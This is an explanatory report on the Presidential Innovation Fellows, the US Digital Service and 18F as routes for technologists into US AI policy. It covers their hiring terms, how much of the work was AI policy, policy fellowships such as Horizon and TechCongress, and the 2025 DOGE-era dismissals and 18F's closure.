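# Short government tours for technologists as a route into US AI policy: the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the US Digital Service and 18F

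## How a short government tour works

Since 2012 the US federal government has recruited engineers, designers, data scientists and product managers from private companies into jobs that last from one to a few years, chiefly through three programmes. The Presidential Innovation Fellows (PIF) began in 2012, and the US Digital Service (USDS) and 18F began in 2014. All three set out to improve the government's own technology rather than regulate anyone else's. But some people have used them to enter AI policy, and how well that works depends a good deal on the terms of the job.

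A person on a short government tour takes a post for a fixed period and then leaves or competes for another. Officials call this a tour of duty. Di Frances, then executive director of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, used the phrase in *Passion and Purpose* (October 2020) for 34 incoming fellows, who would spend a year inside federal agencies as "entrepreneurs in residence".

Unlike a tour, a permanent civil service job has no end date. *Outreach Director GS15*, a posting for a permanent job on PIF's own staff, offers "career conditional" status for three years and full career status after that. The posting comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings, purchasing and shared technology. GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS) division tells applicants that anyone on a fixed term who wants to stay in government has to apply for a different position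 and win it. Political appointees can be dismissed at any time by the administration that chose them and normally leave with it, whereas a technologist on a tour can in principle work through a change of president. Outside organisations also run fellowships, and often pay for them. *Call for Applications* (Chen, 2026), for example, invited political scientists to apply for the American Political Science Association's fellowship in Congress. Fellows at PIF and staff at USDS and 18F, by contrast, drew federal salaries.

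Most tours are in the excepted service, which lets agencies hire faster by filling jobs outside the standard competitive process. GSA's handbook for its technology staff describes excepted terms of one to four years that managers need not advertise on USAJobs, the government's jobs site. But people on those terms do not earn competitive status, which would make it easier to move into a permanent post, and newcomers usually have weaker protection against dismissal. They also serve a trial period, the excepted service's equivalent of probation, during which a manager can dismiss them with little process. On a one-year tour, the trial period can last the whole job.

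### Where the three programmes came from

In August 2012 the White House announced the first 18 Presidential Innovation Fellows, chosen from nearly 700 applicants, who had agreed to spend six months in Washington working on five projects (White House, 2012). The government's personnel office ran the programme at first, and GSA took it over in 2013.

18F grew out of PIF. Roth and Givens (2015), then the heads of GSA and PIF, announced PIF's permanent status in a post. In its introduction to the post, 18F named several former fellows as its own founders. Eaves and Hartley (2025), in *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, recall that many fellows had found work they cared about and did not want to leave. Hartley was one of these fellows and co-founded 18F, so this is an insider's account.

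People often trace both 18F and USDS to the failure of HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans were to buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act. It opened in October 2013 with long delays and a faulty design, and it sent bad data to insurers. The administration brought in a group of private-sector technologists to repair it, and two of the first to help were innovation fellows, according to the White House fact sheet *President Obama Signs Executive Order Making Presidential Innovation Fellows Program Permanent* (2015). The repair worked, and in August 2014 the White House set up USDS to fix other troubled systems. Its first administrator was Mikey Dickerson, who had left Google for the job.

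The failure of HealthCare.gov only partly explains the origin of 18F. The first talks about such a team took place in January 2013, months before the website opened, according to an Inspector General's evaluation attached to Horne (2017), a report by GSA's acting administrator to the government's whistleblower office. The failure made the plan more urgent, and a GSA business case of March 2014 cited it and reported that six cabinet-level agencies wanted help. GSA launched the team that month and named it after its address at 18th and F Streets.

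### An adviser, a White House team and a consultancy

GSA employs each Presidential Innovation Fellow and lends them to another agency as an adviser, an arrangement known as a detail. An agency usually takes one fellow, but may take several.

USDS was a team in the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending. It chose its own projects and usually approached agencies first, according to *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016), presented to Congress by its audit office, the Government Accountability Office. Congress paid for USDS through a fund for overseeing federal IT and asked for regular progress reports in return, according to the *2016 Report to Congress* (U.S. Digital Service, 2016). Spending was modest, at about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2015.

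18F worked for agencies that requested its help and billed them for it. It drew its running costs from a revolving GSA fund, which it had to repay from its fees, and by fiscal year 2016 it charged $205 an hour for its most senior staff. Eaves and Hartley argue that this arrangement forced 18F to prove its worth to customers while giving it time to build tools that many agencies could share. But the Inspector General found that staff spent only 48% of their time on billable work and that 18F had lost $31.66 million between its launch and June 2016. GSA's leaders replied that other programmes on the same fund also lost money in their early years. Horne concluded that the funding model was lawful but that managers had broken the law by failing to recover their costs. Eaves and Hartley concede that the constant need to sell sometimes kept 18F from working on the most critical problems.

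### One fellow's year, from proposal to exit

A PIF tour begins with an agency that has a problem for a fellow to work on and the money to pay for one. For the 2026 class, agencies had until December 18, 2025 to submit GSA's *PIF Agency Engagement Proposal*. The problem had to be a priority for the agency or the nation, the work had to have a clear public benefit, and it had to be at an early enough stage for a fellow to shape it. The agency also had to state how it would pay. GSA put the cost at more than $380,000 a year per fellow, which is over twice the fellow's salary because it includes overhead.

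Meanwhile, GSA recruits candidates, who must pass a review by a panel of specialists and interviews on skills and behaviour before any agency sees them. An undated posting, GSA's *PIF*, excluded current federal employees and GSA contractors, so the programme was a way into the federal government rather than a way to move within it. Applicants can name a project they would like but are not guaranteed an interview for it.

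The agency then interviews the candidates who passed. It makes the final selection, according to PIF's page for agencies, *Work with us*, although Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* describes GSA as choosing the fellows.

The successful candidate must first pass a background check, which can take weeks or months. GSA then hires them as a full-time federal employee and assigns them to the agency under an interagency agreement, through which the agency reimburses GSA. Placements in the White House or the Defense Department often require a higher clearance, as PIF explains in *Common questions*. The fellow must live in the Washington area and pays for the move.

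In April 2026 GSA announced 17 fellows at ten agencies. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* lists their placements, including three in the cybersecurity division of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one in the State Department's passport office and one in the Coast Guard's bridge programme.

After twelve months the fellow leaves, unless fellow and agency agree to extend, up to a total of two years. PIF does not place people in permanent jobs, though many find one. (The US Digital Corps, a GSA fellowship for people early in their careers, did let fellows convert to permanent posts.)

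### Pay, length and seniority

Federal salaries follow the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. Most tour positions are at the top of the scale. The figures below come from different years, so they are not strictly comparable.

| Programme | Length | Grade and pay | Seniority | How hired | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | One year, extendable to two | GS-15, step 1: $163,964 in Washington (January 2024) | Mid-career to senior | Time-limited appointment by PIF's director (2017 statute) | Presidential Innovation Fellows |
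| USDS | Up to two years, renewable once (November 2015) | General Schedule, capped at $195,200 (2025) | Mid-career to senior | 52 of about 98 staff under Schedule A, an excepted-service authority; 39 as intermittent consultants (November 2015) | Powner |
| 18F | Up to two years, renewable once (March 2016) | About 80% of staff at GS-14 or GS-15 (March 2016) | Mostly senior | 162 of 173 staff under Schedule A (March 2016) | Powner; Horne |

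The $195,200 ceiling in GSA's pay guide applied to everyone on the General Schedule. Besides short tours, 18F's parent division had terms of up to four or eight years and some permanent jobs, according to GSA's guide to its job postings.

### What the law protects

Barack Obama's executive order of August 17, 2015 turned PIF from a pilot into a standing programme. The order, which CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* reproduces, directed GSA to establish the programme and appoint fellows, generally for six months to two years. It was subject to available funding and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. A later president could have revoked it by signing another order.

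Congress closed that gap with the *TALENT Act of 2017*, which became law on January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office. The Act requires the head of GSA to continue the programme, appoint a director and provide staff and resources. Terms must run between six months and two years, and agencies must ensure that each fellow works closely with senior officials. An administration therefore cannot abolish PIF outright unless Congress changes the law.

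The Act's guarantee is weaker than it looks. The Act lets the director cap the number of fellows but sets no minimum, so GSA could probably comply with a very small class. It authorises no new money, and host agencies pay for fellows, so the number of places depends on what those agencies are willing to spend. Projects must be "consistent with the President's goals", so the work can change with each election. The Act also doesn't entitle fellows to finish their terms.

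No comparable law required anyone to keep USDS or 18F going. Congress gave USDS money, but in January 2025 an executive order was enough to rename it the US DOGE Service and move it out of the budget office, as Scripps News' *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service* recounts. 18F rested on an internal GSA order and on general statutes that let agencies buy services from one another, and GSA closed it in March 2025. The difference was already visible in the House debate on the TALENT Act (Congressional Record, 2017), where the Democrat Steny Hoyer praised all three programmes but could only "hope" that the next administration would continue USDS and 18F.

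### Why make the jobs short?

Pay is the most practical reason to keep tours short. A senior engineer at a large technology company can earn far more than the federal pay ceiling, and former USDS staff told Scripps News that joining almost always meant a significant cut. More people will accept a pay cut for a year or two than for a career. A fixed term also reduces the risk for both sides, since the technologist can go back to industry and the agency has not committed to a permanent salary.

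The other argument is about skills. Dickerson told the Government Accountability Office that USDS generally avoided permanent appointments so it could keep bringing in new people and ideas. Eaves and Hartley similarly argue that because government buys most of its technology, which changes quickly, it helps to have buyers who have recently worked with it.

The standard objection to short tours is that the knowledge leaves with the person. Members of Congress pressed it at a hearing in June 2016, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016). Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, worried that USDS teams might "parachute into the agency", fix what they took to be the problem and leave, without the support of the agency's chief information officer. Powner gave this worry some support, testifying that only one of four agencies examined had defined how its digital team and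 its information officer should work together. Hurd objected more to poor coordination than to short terms, and seven months later he managed the TALENT Act on the House floor.

Defenders reply that many people stay. By August 2015, according to the White House, 35 of the 96 fellows recruited had stayed in government in new roles, including the chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs and the chief data officer of the Commerce Department. The share among those who had finished was probably higher, since some of the 96 were still serving. But the number comes from a fact sheet promoting the programme, and it does not show how long they stayed or whether they kept working on the projects they had started.

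Products can also continue after the people who built them leave. 18F handed several, including the hosting service Cloud.gov, to permanent teams in its parent division. These handovers seem a better answer to the objection than the survey Powner reported, in which 23 of 26 responding managers were satisfied with 18F and all nine with USDS. The survey covered projects under way or recently completed, so it was too early to tell what would happen after the short-term staff left.

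Neither reply helps a fellow who wants to stay but cannot find an opening. In November 2026, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* on a House bill meant to help such fellows. The two-year terms of the new US Tech Force partly prompted the bill.

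## How much of the work was AI policy

Some people on these tours have worked on AI policy, but most of the AI projects the government has publicly described involved using AI inside an agency. Official announcements often call both "AI" work, so a technologist who wants to get into policy has to check which kind a job involves.

AI work in government falls into three kinds. The first is policy on AI in society, which covers the rules, standards, spending and strategy that affect companies and the public, such as export controls on advanced chips. The second is rules for government use, which govern how federal agencies may buy and run AI. The third is AI implementation, which means building, buying or deploying a system for an agency's own use. The first two are AI policy work, but implementation usually isn't.

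### Where the lines blur

The host agency's name doesn't reliably show whether a fellow worked on AI policy. In 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, took a fellow named Natasha Bansgopaul onto its AI team to help define transparency in AI. This was part of what NIST (2021) called a key focus on trustworthy AI in its research and standards. The work was policy on AI in society because companies as well as government agencies use NIST's standards.

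NIST's two fellows in 2026 both work on manufacturing, according to their Presidential Innovation Fellows profiles (*Yosh Miller* and *Osazee Paul*). Miller wants to help start-ups in advanced manufacturing, which isn't AI policy. Paul works on how American manufacturers adopt frontier technology, which is harder to classify. One aim of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is to support the adoption of AI throughout the economy (NIST, 2026). If the technology Paul works on is mostly AI, his job is arguably a form of AI policy, though very different from deciding what AI companies may do.

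A fellow who writes an agency's AI rules is doing policy, but how far the rules reach depends on the agency. Rules on which chatbots staff may use bind only the staff, whereas a regulator's rules can bind companies. According to GSA (2024), the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, took on a fellow in 2024 to evaluate how AI could make mortgage lending more transparent and accessible. The fellow's work was policy on AI in society if the agency used the findings to supervise the mortgage market, but implementation if it used them only to choose its own software.

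A fellow who builds a tool to help officials process construction permits is doing AI implementation, even if the tool has large effects on what gets built. The fellow may have to decide how far officials can rely on the model's output, which is a small piece of rule-making, but the rule applies only to that system.

### The AI Talent Surge

The Biden administration used PIF and USDS to recruit AI specialists in a campaign called the National AI Talent Surge, which began with an executive order in October 2023. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, an April 2024 progress report from the Executive Office of the President, lists three aims for the hiring: to find and launch uses of AI in government services; to write and enforce rules on AI that protect rights, safety and privacy; and to build research infrastructure and oversee federal research and development.

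Policy was therefore an explicit purpose of the Surge, but the report does not break down the hires by aim, so it is impossible to tell how many did policy work.

PIF and the US Digital Corps, GSA's early-career fellowship, together received more than 2,500 applications for AI and "AI-enabling" jobs in the two weeks after the order. They expected to hire 114 people in 2024, 34 as innovation fellows and 80 in the Digital Corps. Of the 114, 35 would be AI-specific fellows, 51 would be AI-enabling fellows, and about a quarter would be neither. The "AI-enabling" label was also loose, since the report's list of AI and AI-enabling roles includes lawyers, product managers and recruiters as well as data scientists and software engineers.

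The AI work the report credits to USDS was mostly implementation. USDS staff helped the Social Security Administration bring AI into its operations, helped the Department of Homeland Security set up three trials of generative AI, and helped the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI staff. USDS attracted 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with AI or AI-enabling expertise. It had hired 23 technologists and expected eight more AI and AI-enabling experts by May 1, 2024.

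Agencies hired more people for AI work directly than through these programmes. By the end of March 2024, they had directly hired more than 150 people into AI and AI-enabling roles, while the talent programmes expected to bring in 94 by the summer.

### The fellows of 2024 and 2026

In June 2024 GSA announced the first PIF class devoted entirely to AI. *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence* lists 11 fellows at eight agencies, including three at the Justice Department and two at the Defense Department. The 2026 class had 17 fellows at ten agencies, but it was not limited to AI, and GSA described only three of its projects. The table sorts the published projects of both classes by the kind of work they seem to involve.

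| Class | Published project | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (AI only) | AI for the electric grid and for energy permits | AI implementation |
| June 2024 (AI only) | AI in health care services at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | AI implementation |
| June 2024 (AI only) | AI in mortgage lending | Policy on AI in society, if it informed supervision |
| June 2024 (AI only) | AI to widen access to justice while limiting harm to consumers | Unclear: policy on AI in society or implementation |
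| 2026 | AI tools to speed up permits for infrastructure | AI implementation |
| 2026 | An AI-ready workforce and automation at Veterans Affairs | AI implementation |
| 2026 | Carrying out a law on reporting cyber incidents | Cybersecurity policy, not AI |

None of the three projects from 2026 is clearly AI policy. The permitting work continued a theme from 2024, when the Energy Department wanted AI tools to speed up approval of clean energy projects. This suggests implementation projects can survive a change of president fairly easily if the new administration finds its own use for them.

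The 2024 class had at least one fellow in an office with real influence over AI policy. Arushi Saxena went to the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for how agencies use AI. Dominic Mancini, a senior official in its regulatory office, looked forward to the fellows' ideas on gaining AI's benefits while reducing its risks. In 2026, according to the list of placements in FedScoop, the only fellow in the Executive Office of the President joined the Council on Environmental Quality. Adam Mansour, in the office of Veterans Affairs' chief technology officer and chief AI officer, may well help write that department's internal AI rules. Most of the other placements have no obvious link to AI policy, including those in offices for fisheries, nuclear energy and passports.

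This comparison makes the change look bigger than it probably was, because GSA recruited the June 2024 class specifically for AI. The general class of March 2024 is a fairer comparison for 2026. GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* lists 21 fellows at 14 agencies with a "broader technology focus". A few months later, GSA described the same 21 people as already supporting AI projects. Both descriptions could be accurate, so the label "AI" is a poor guide to what a fellow does.

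The places are also hard to get. East Tennessee State University, where one of the 2026 fellows teaches computing, reported 1,200 applicants. There were 17 places, so about 1.4% of applicants got in.

The US Tech Force, the larger programme that the administration announced in December 2025, seems to lean towards implementation too. The project types it lists are AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, examined the programme's published materials and concluded in *US Tech Force* that it is probably more about modernising old government systems than about evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models, which is CAISI's work. LawAI argues that evaluation would fit the programme's broad aims and would attract strong candidates, since few jobs outside government offer similar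 national security work.

### Does a tour lead on to AI policy?

A tour spent on implementation could still be a way into policy if fellows later took policy jobs, but there is little data on how many did. GSA wrote in 2024 that many innovation fellows go on to federal careers, at agencies such as Veterans Affairs and in the White House. It did not say what share do.

The Digital Corps has published better figures. According to GSA, 97% of its first class of 38 finished the fellowship, and 95% of those graduates stayed in the federal government. Chris Kuang, who directs the programme, reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (2026) that 87% of the 71 fellows who graduated in late July 2026 were continuing in full-time government roles. But Digital Corps fellows can convert to a permanent post, which probably makes these rates higher than a Presidential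 Innovation Fellow should expect. The rates also count any government job. At the graduation, fellows presented a medical research archive, a website for approved cloud services and a dashboard for overseeing organ transplants, none of which is AI policy.

Olivia Zhu is the clearest example of a Presidential Innovation Fellow who moved into AI policy. According to GSA, by June 2024 Zhu was handling AI policy as an assistant director in the White House science office, and had worked on Biden's AI executive order and the policy for agencies' own use of AI. Zhu said the fellowship helped with the move from the technology industry to government.

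Several others with similar public records came through Congress instead. Jason Liang, a former product manager at the AI data company Scale AI, was a technology policy fellow in the House of Representatives before joining CAISI. He now evaluates AI systems there for national security risks, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank (*Jason Liang*). Connor Sandagata and Ilona Bodnar moved from congressional fellowships into permanent staff jobs in 2025. Sandagata advises Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on AI and export controls, and Bodnar covers AI and other emerging technologies for the Senate's homeland security committee.

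Such cases show that the move is possible, but not how often it happens. GSA quoted Zhu in an announcement promoting the programme, and fellows who looked for an AI policy job and didn't find one are much less likely to appear in public accounts.

The best evidence on whether fellowships in general keep people in government comes from a Harvard study, *Getting your foot in the door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025). It followed 2,141 people who had either completed one of four public service fellowships or reached the final stage of selection without taking part. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than the other finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap shrank over time but remained eight years after the programme began. But 57% of the finalists who did not take part also worked in government at some point.

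The study's design removes fixed differences between fellows and finalists, but selectors may also have favoured people who were more likely to stay. The four programmes it covered did not include PIF or either of the main technology policy fellowships. It is reasonable to think that a tour makes a later government job more likely, but the study does not show that the job would involve AI policy.

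### Fellowships built for policy

The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress exist to put technical people into policy jobs, so their fellows do not have to make that move later. Horizon places experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. Its 2027 call, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni. According to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), the nonprofit of that name, which runs the fellowship, says its programmes have helped over 150 people move into emerging technology policy in three years. This figure is a total, not a success rate, and includes technologies other than AI.

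TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices and committees. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, of whom 35 had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). That is about 27%, not counting fellows who took policy jobs elsewhere. Of the five who joined the staff in 2025, two, Sandagata and Bodnar, have portfolios that explicitly include AI. The other three cover subjects such as defence technology, consumer protection and export controls on emerging technology.

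The work TechCongress fellows do during their fellowship is much closer to AI policy than most PIF projects are. Fellows supported a 2023 Senate bill that would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems (TechCongress, 2025). But the programme is small. It hoped to recruit 20 people for 2026 and placed 15, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

Outside donors fund these fellowships, whereas the host agency pays for an innovation fellow. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Good Ventures, another Moskovitz organisation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government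 offices, secured influence* reports these figures and explains that a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government.

The main concern in the article is that fellows have worked on issues their funders care about. Two worked on export controls, one at a House committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress".

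Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have a range of political views, and that only the host directs a fellow's work. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. The Examiner counted nine congressional placements with Republicans and six with Democrats, which somewhat supports the claim of balance.

There is little evidence of improper influence. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, and a person close to Horizon said that some fellows are sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism. Stretton's charge against the AI industry also fits the case poorly, since export controls restrict sales by chip companies such as Nvidia. But Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Even if hosts direct all the work, funders affect which experts an understaffed office can get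 for free, and an office is likely to do more on subjects its staff know well.

TechCongress has tried to limit this problem by spreading its funding. It told applicants in a job posting that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget or has a say in who becomes a fellow or where they work. It also says it has placed equal numbers of fellows with each party in recent years.

### What a career guide recommends

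In November 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, published *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to US AI policy jobs. The guide advises readers to build skills and contacts early, work backwards from the issues they think matter most, and choose institutions that control money or rules or can influence those that do. For people who expect the key decisions on AI within three to five years, it suggests fellowships that get them "in the room" quickly, and names Horizon and TechCongress. It does not mention PIF, USDS or 18F.

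80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) also left PIF off its list of recommended fellowships, but the group's newer career review, *AI policy in the US government*, names PIF as one way into White House offices that work on AI. So the omission from the November 2025 guide probably shouldn't count as advice against the programme. Some of that guide's reasoning favours a tour, since it warns newcomers against insisting on an AI job from the start, when general experience of government can be worth more. The career review discourages people from starting in a junior civil service post, which PIF fellows avoid because they start as senior advisers.

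There are two reasons to treat these recommendations with some caution. The newer review still suggests the Presidential Management Fellowship, which LawAI says the government discontinued in 2025. In the 2023 revision, 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder, so it has shared a major funder with the fellowship it recommends most consistently.

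## The 2025 cuts: a closed office, a changed mission and dismissed fellows

All three programmes lost people in the first six weeks of Donald Trump's second term. USDS stayed in the White House but got a new mission. GSA closed 18F. PIF continued, but GSA dismissed some of the fellows partway through their tours.

### USDS: the same office with different work

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) within USDS. Elon Musk publicly led the cost-cutting initiative. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), renamed USDS the US DOGE Service and placed it under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. Within the service, it set up a temporary organisation to pursue an 18-month "DOGE agenda" and end on July 4, 2026. It also required agencies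 to form DOGE teams of at least four employees each.

The new mission, as written, was close to the old one. The order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and software, and some USDS staff told Scripps News that this had made them cautiously optimistic. But the order left open whether existing projects would continue and staff would keep their jobs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025) pointed out.

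DOGE representatives began holding 15-minute interviews with USDS staff the day after the inauguration. Employees told Scripps News that the interviewers refused to give their last names and asked which colleagues might not be worth keeping. A former employee told Fortune (2025) that staff heard at a meeting the following week that "the agency you joined no longer exists".

The dismissals came on February 14. One employee learned from an unsigned email that USDS no longer needed their services because of "restructuring and changes to USDS's mission", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed*. One dismissed employee publicly estimated that about 50 people had lost their jobs, while another knew of 29.

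The Associated Press counted about 40 people dismissed from USDS, only one of them an engineer (Slodysko and Tau, 2025, *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse*). Most of the others were designers, product managers, and human resources and contracting staff. Musk apparently wanted to keep technical talent, so an engineer on a USDS tour was probably safer than a designer. The engineer, Jonathan Kamens, had endorsed Kamala Harris on a personal blog and criticised Musk to colleagues, and believed the dismissal was political.

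Twenty-one of the remaining staff resigned together on February 25. In their letter, they accused several of the January interviewers of asking about political loyalty and showing little technical ability. They refused to use their skills to "compromise core government systems" or dismantle public services, and warned that the earlier dismissals had made those systems less safe.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that protests and lawsuits would not stop Trump from making the government more efficient and accountable. After the February 14 dismissals, another spokesman had told Nextgov/FCW that Trump had a mandate to root out waste, fraud and abuse. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped create USDS, objected that the administration had just fired some of the people best able to make government efficient.

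The administration can reasonably claim the right to redirect a White House office after an election, but neither of its statements addressed the staff's more specific complaint that the cuts had stopped useful work. Employees told Scripps News that they had been working on disease tracking, child tax credit payments and veterans' access to health care. Itir Cole, a technologist who resigned in February, said that productivity had come to "a complete halt". These accounts come from seven current and former employees, most of them anonymous, and do not show how much work was lost across the office.

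Published headcounts for USDS conflict, as the table shows.

| Date | Reported staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 220 | Congressional Research Service |
| Late 2024 | More than 200 | Nextgov/FCW |
| January 2025 | Upwards of 160 | Scripps News, from staff |
| Between the February dismissals and resignations | About 65 | Slodysko and Tau |
| March 14, 2025 | 79 "dedicated employees" | Scripps News, from staff |

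The last two figures are the hardest to reconcile, because 65 remaining staff minus 21 resignations leaves about 44 in March, not 79. The March count may include new arrivals or people on loan to other agencies, but that is a guess. By the Scripps News figures alone, USDS lost about half its staff in under two months.

Better numbers have been hard to get, partly because the administration claimed that moving USDS out of the budget office had exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. By the time Scripps News published its investigation, a judge had ordered DOGE to comply with records requests.

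DOGE formally shut down on July 4, 2026 (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). Musk's recruits had already moved on, according to *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026). But the 2025 order says that ending the temporary organisation does not terminate anything else the order created. The US DOGE Service, its administrator and its software modernisation programme therefore formally remained in place.

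It is much less clear how many technologists still work there. The Government Accountability Office published new figures on DOGE's size in August 2026, but agencies refused to give it some of the information it wanted, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*. The office survives, but its unclear staffing and mission make it a weak route for someone planning a tour.

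### 18F: an office abolished

At 1 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, 2025, Thomas Shedd, the director of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, told 18F's staff by email that their office was "non-critical" and would close. He attributed the decision to "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*. GSA put the staff on leave immediately and gave them 60 days' notice.

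Reports of how many people lost their jobs range from about 80 to 100. Two affected employees told Nextgov/FCW it was about 90, and a GSA employee told Federal News Network it was about 85 (*After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*). Lindsay Young, 18F's executive director, wrote of "100 people", probably a round number, in a post that MeriTalk quoted.

Shedd attributed the closure to Trump's February order for large-scale layoffs and a GSA memo that required cuts to "non-essential consulting". GSA defined this as contracts that merely produced a report, research, coaching or an "artifact". Federal News Network noted that 18F did more than that. For example, it had helped build Direct File, the tax agency's free online filing system. GSA's leaders had also told managers in early February to halve spending. A GSA spokesperson told MeriTalk that the agency would keep looking for the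 most effective technology for its customers and taxpayers.

About a month before the email, Musk posted that 18F was "deleted", sharing another account's description of it as a "far left government computer office". The post makes it hard to believe that the closure resulted only from a review of which functions were essential, although the administration may also have had financial reasons.

The administration could cite some problems in 18F's record. GSA's Inspector General had found early losses and poor cost recovery. Federal News Network also recounts a 2023 finding that 18F lied to agencies about the security of Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. Customers were told that Login.gov met the federal standard for verifying identity, but it never had.

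But this history doesn't explain what GSA chose to close. In March 2025 Shedd listed Login.gov among the products GSA would keep, according to FedScoop. Federal News Network judged that the office had regained some of its customers' trust over the previous four years or so. Direct File had also grown from 12 states to 25.

Young argued that 18F became a target because it had shown that government services could be efficient. Former staff write in 18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025) that by February 2025 the office was charging other agencies $250 an hour, had tens of millions of dollars of work waiting and could not meet demand. They add that its work "mostly paid for itself", so even by their account 18F may not have covered all its costs. But closing an office that earns most of its budget from fees saves far less than its payroll, and its customers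 may have to pay someone else to do the work.

### The 18F appeal

On May 28, 2025, Young, four colleagues and a proposed class of about 80 others filed the appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissals. They argue that GSA had no valid reason for the layoff and that Musk, DOGE and the White House directed it, although the rules require the agency to make its own decision.

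The appellants also dispute the procedure. In a normal reduction in force, an agency ranks employees in similar jobs, and those with a stronger claim to stay can sometimes displace others. GSA treated 18F as a separate unit, so its staff could not compete for comparable jobs elsewhere in the agency. When they asked for the rankings, GSA replied that it was liquidating the office and had not considered anyone's standing. The appellants say GSA advertised similar jobs within about 30 days.

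Third, they claim that the administration retaliated against them for their perceived politics, for defending diversity programmes and for resisting DOGE's access to sensitive systems. Musk's posts give some support to the claim about perceived politics. The claim about access is harder to judge from the appeal alone, which gives only one side's account.

The class included both fixed-term and permanent employees, all with more than a year of service. Neither holding a permanent post nor completing a trial period protected them once GSA abolished the whole office.

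The former staff, writing as 18F (2026), said the appeal was still pending on March 1, 2026. By then, many had found new jobs in state and local government, nonprofits and companies.

Its prospects look poor, at least as a group case. In March 2026, two lawyers for federal workers wrote in Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* (2026) that they knew of no Board ruling on any of the administration's reductions in force. They also reported that the Board had refused to hear layoff appeals as class cases, even when employees shared a complaint about missing rankings, one of 18F's main complaints.

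The Board is short of members. Trump had fired its chairwoman before the 18F staff appealed, as Newsday reported. By April 2026 it had two members, and one of them had stepped aside in about 40% of appeals against its judges' decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026). In those cases the judge's decision stands, so a ruling for or against the 18F staff could stand by default.

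### PIF and the Digital Corps: programmes that outlived their fellows' jobs

GSA had started dismissing fellows more than two weeks before it closed 18F. On February 12, 2025, it fired dozens of people in Technology Transformation Services, mostly those on short-term appointments or probation. They included Presidential Innovation Fellows, though it is unclear how many. WIRED first reported the firings, citing unnamed sources, and The Daily Beast's *Dozens Fired in DOGE's Latest 'Coercive' Move on Key Agency* repeated its account. WIRED reportedly said the US Digital Corps, GSA's early-career fellowship, had lost about 50 of its 70 members.

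Before the dismissals, DOGE representatives asked Digital Corps fellows to show their code, some of which contained sensitive information, according to a source in FedScoop's *GSA staff reinterviewed by DOGE prior to terminating probationary employees*. GSA replied that Shedd had set up the meetings to understand the division's technical work.

Fellows in their first year were easy to dismiss because they were still in the trial period. Talking Points Memo noted at the time that the firings affected staff hired in the previous year. An agency normally has to give an established employee notice and a chance to respond, and in a layoff it has to follow the ranking procedure. A first-year innovation fellow was among the easiest employees to remove, even if they were a senior engineer on a top government salary.

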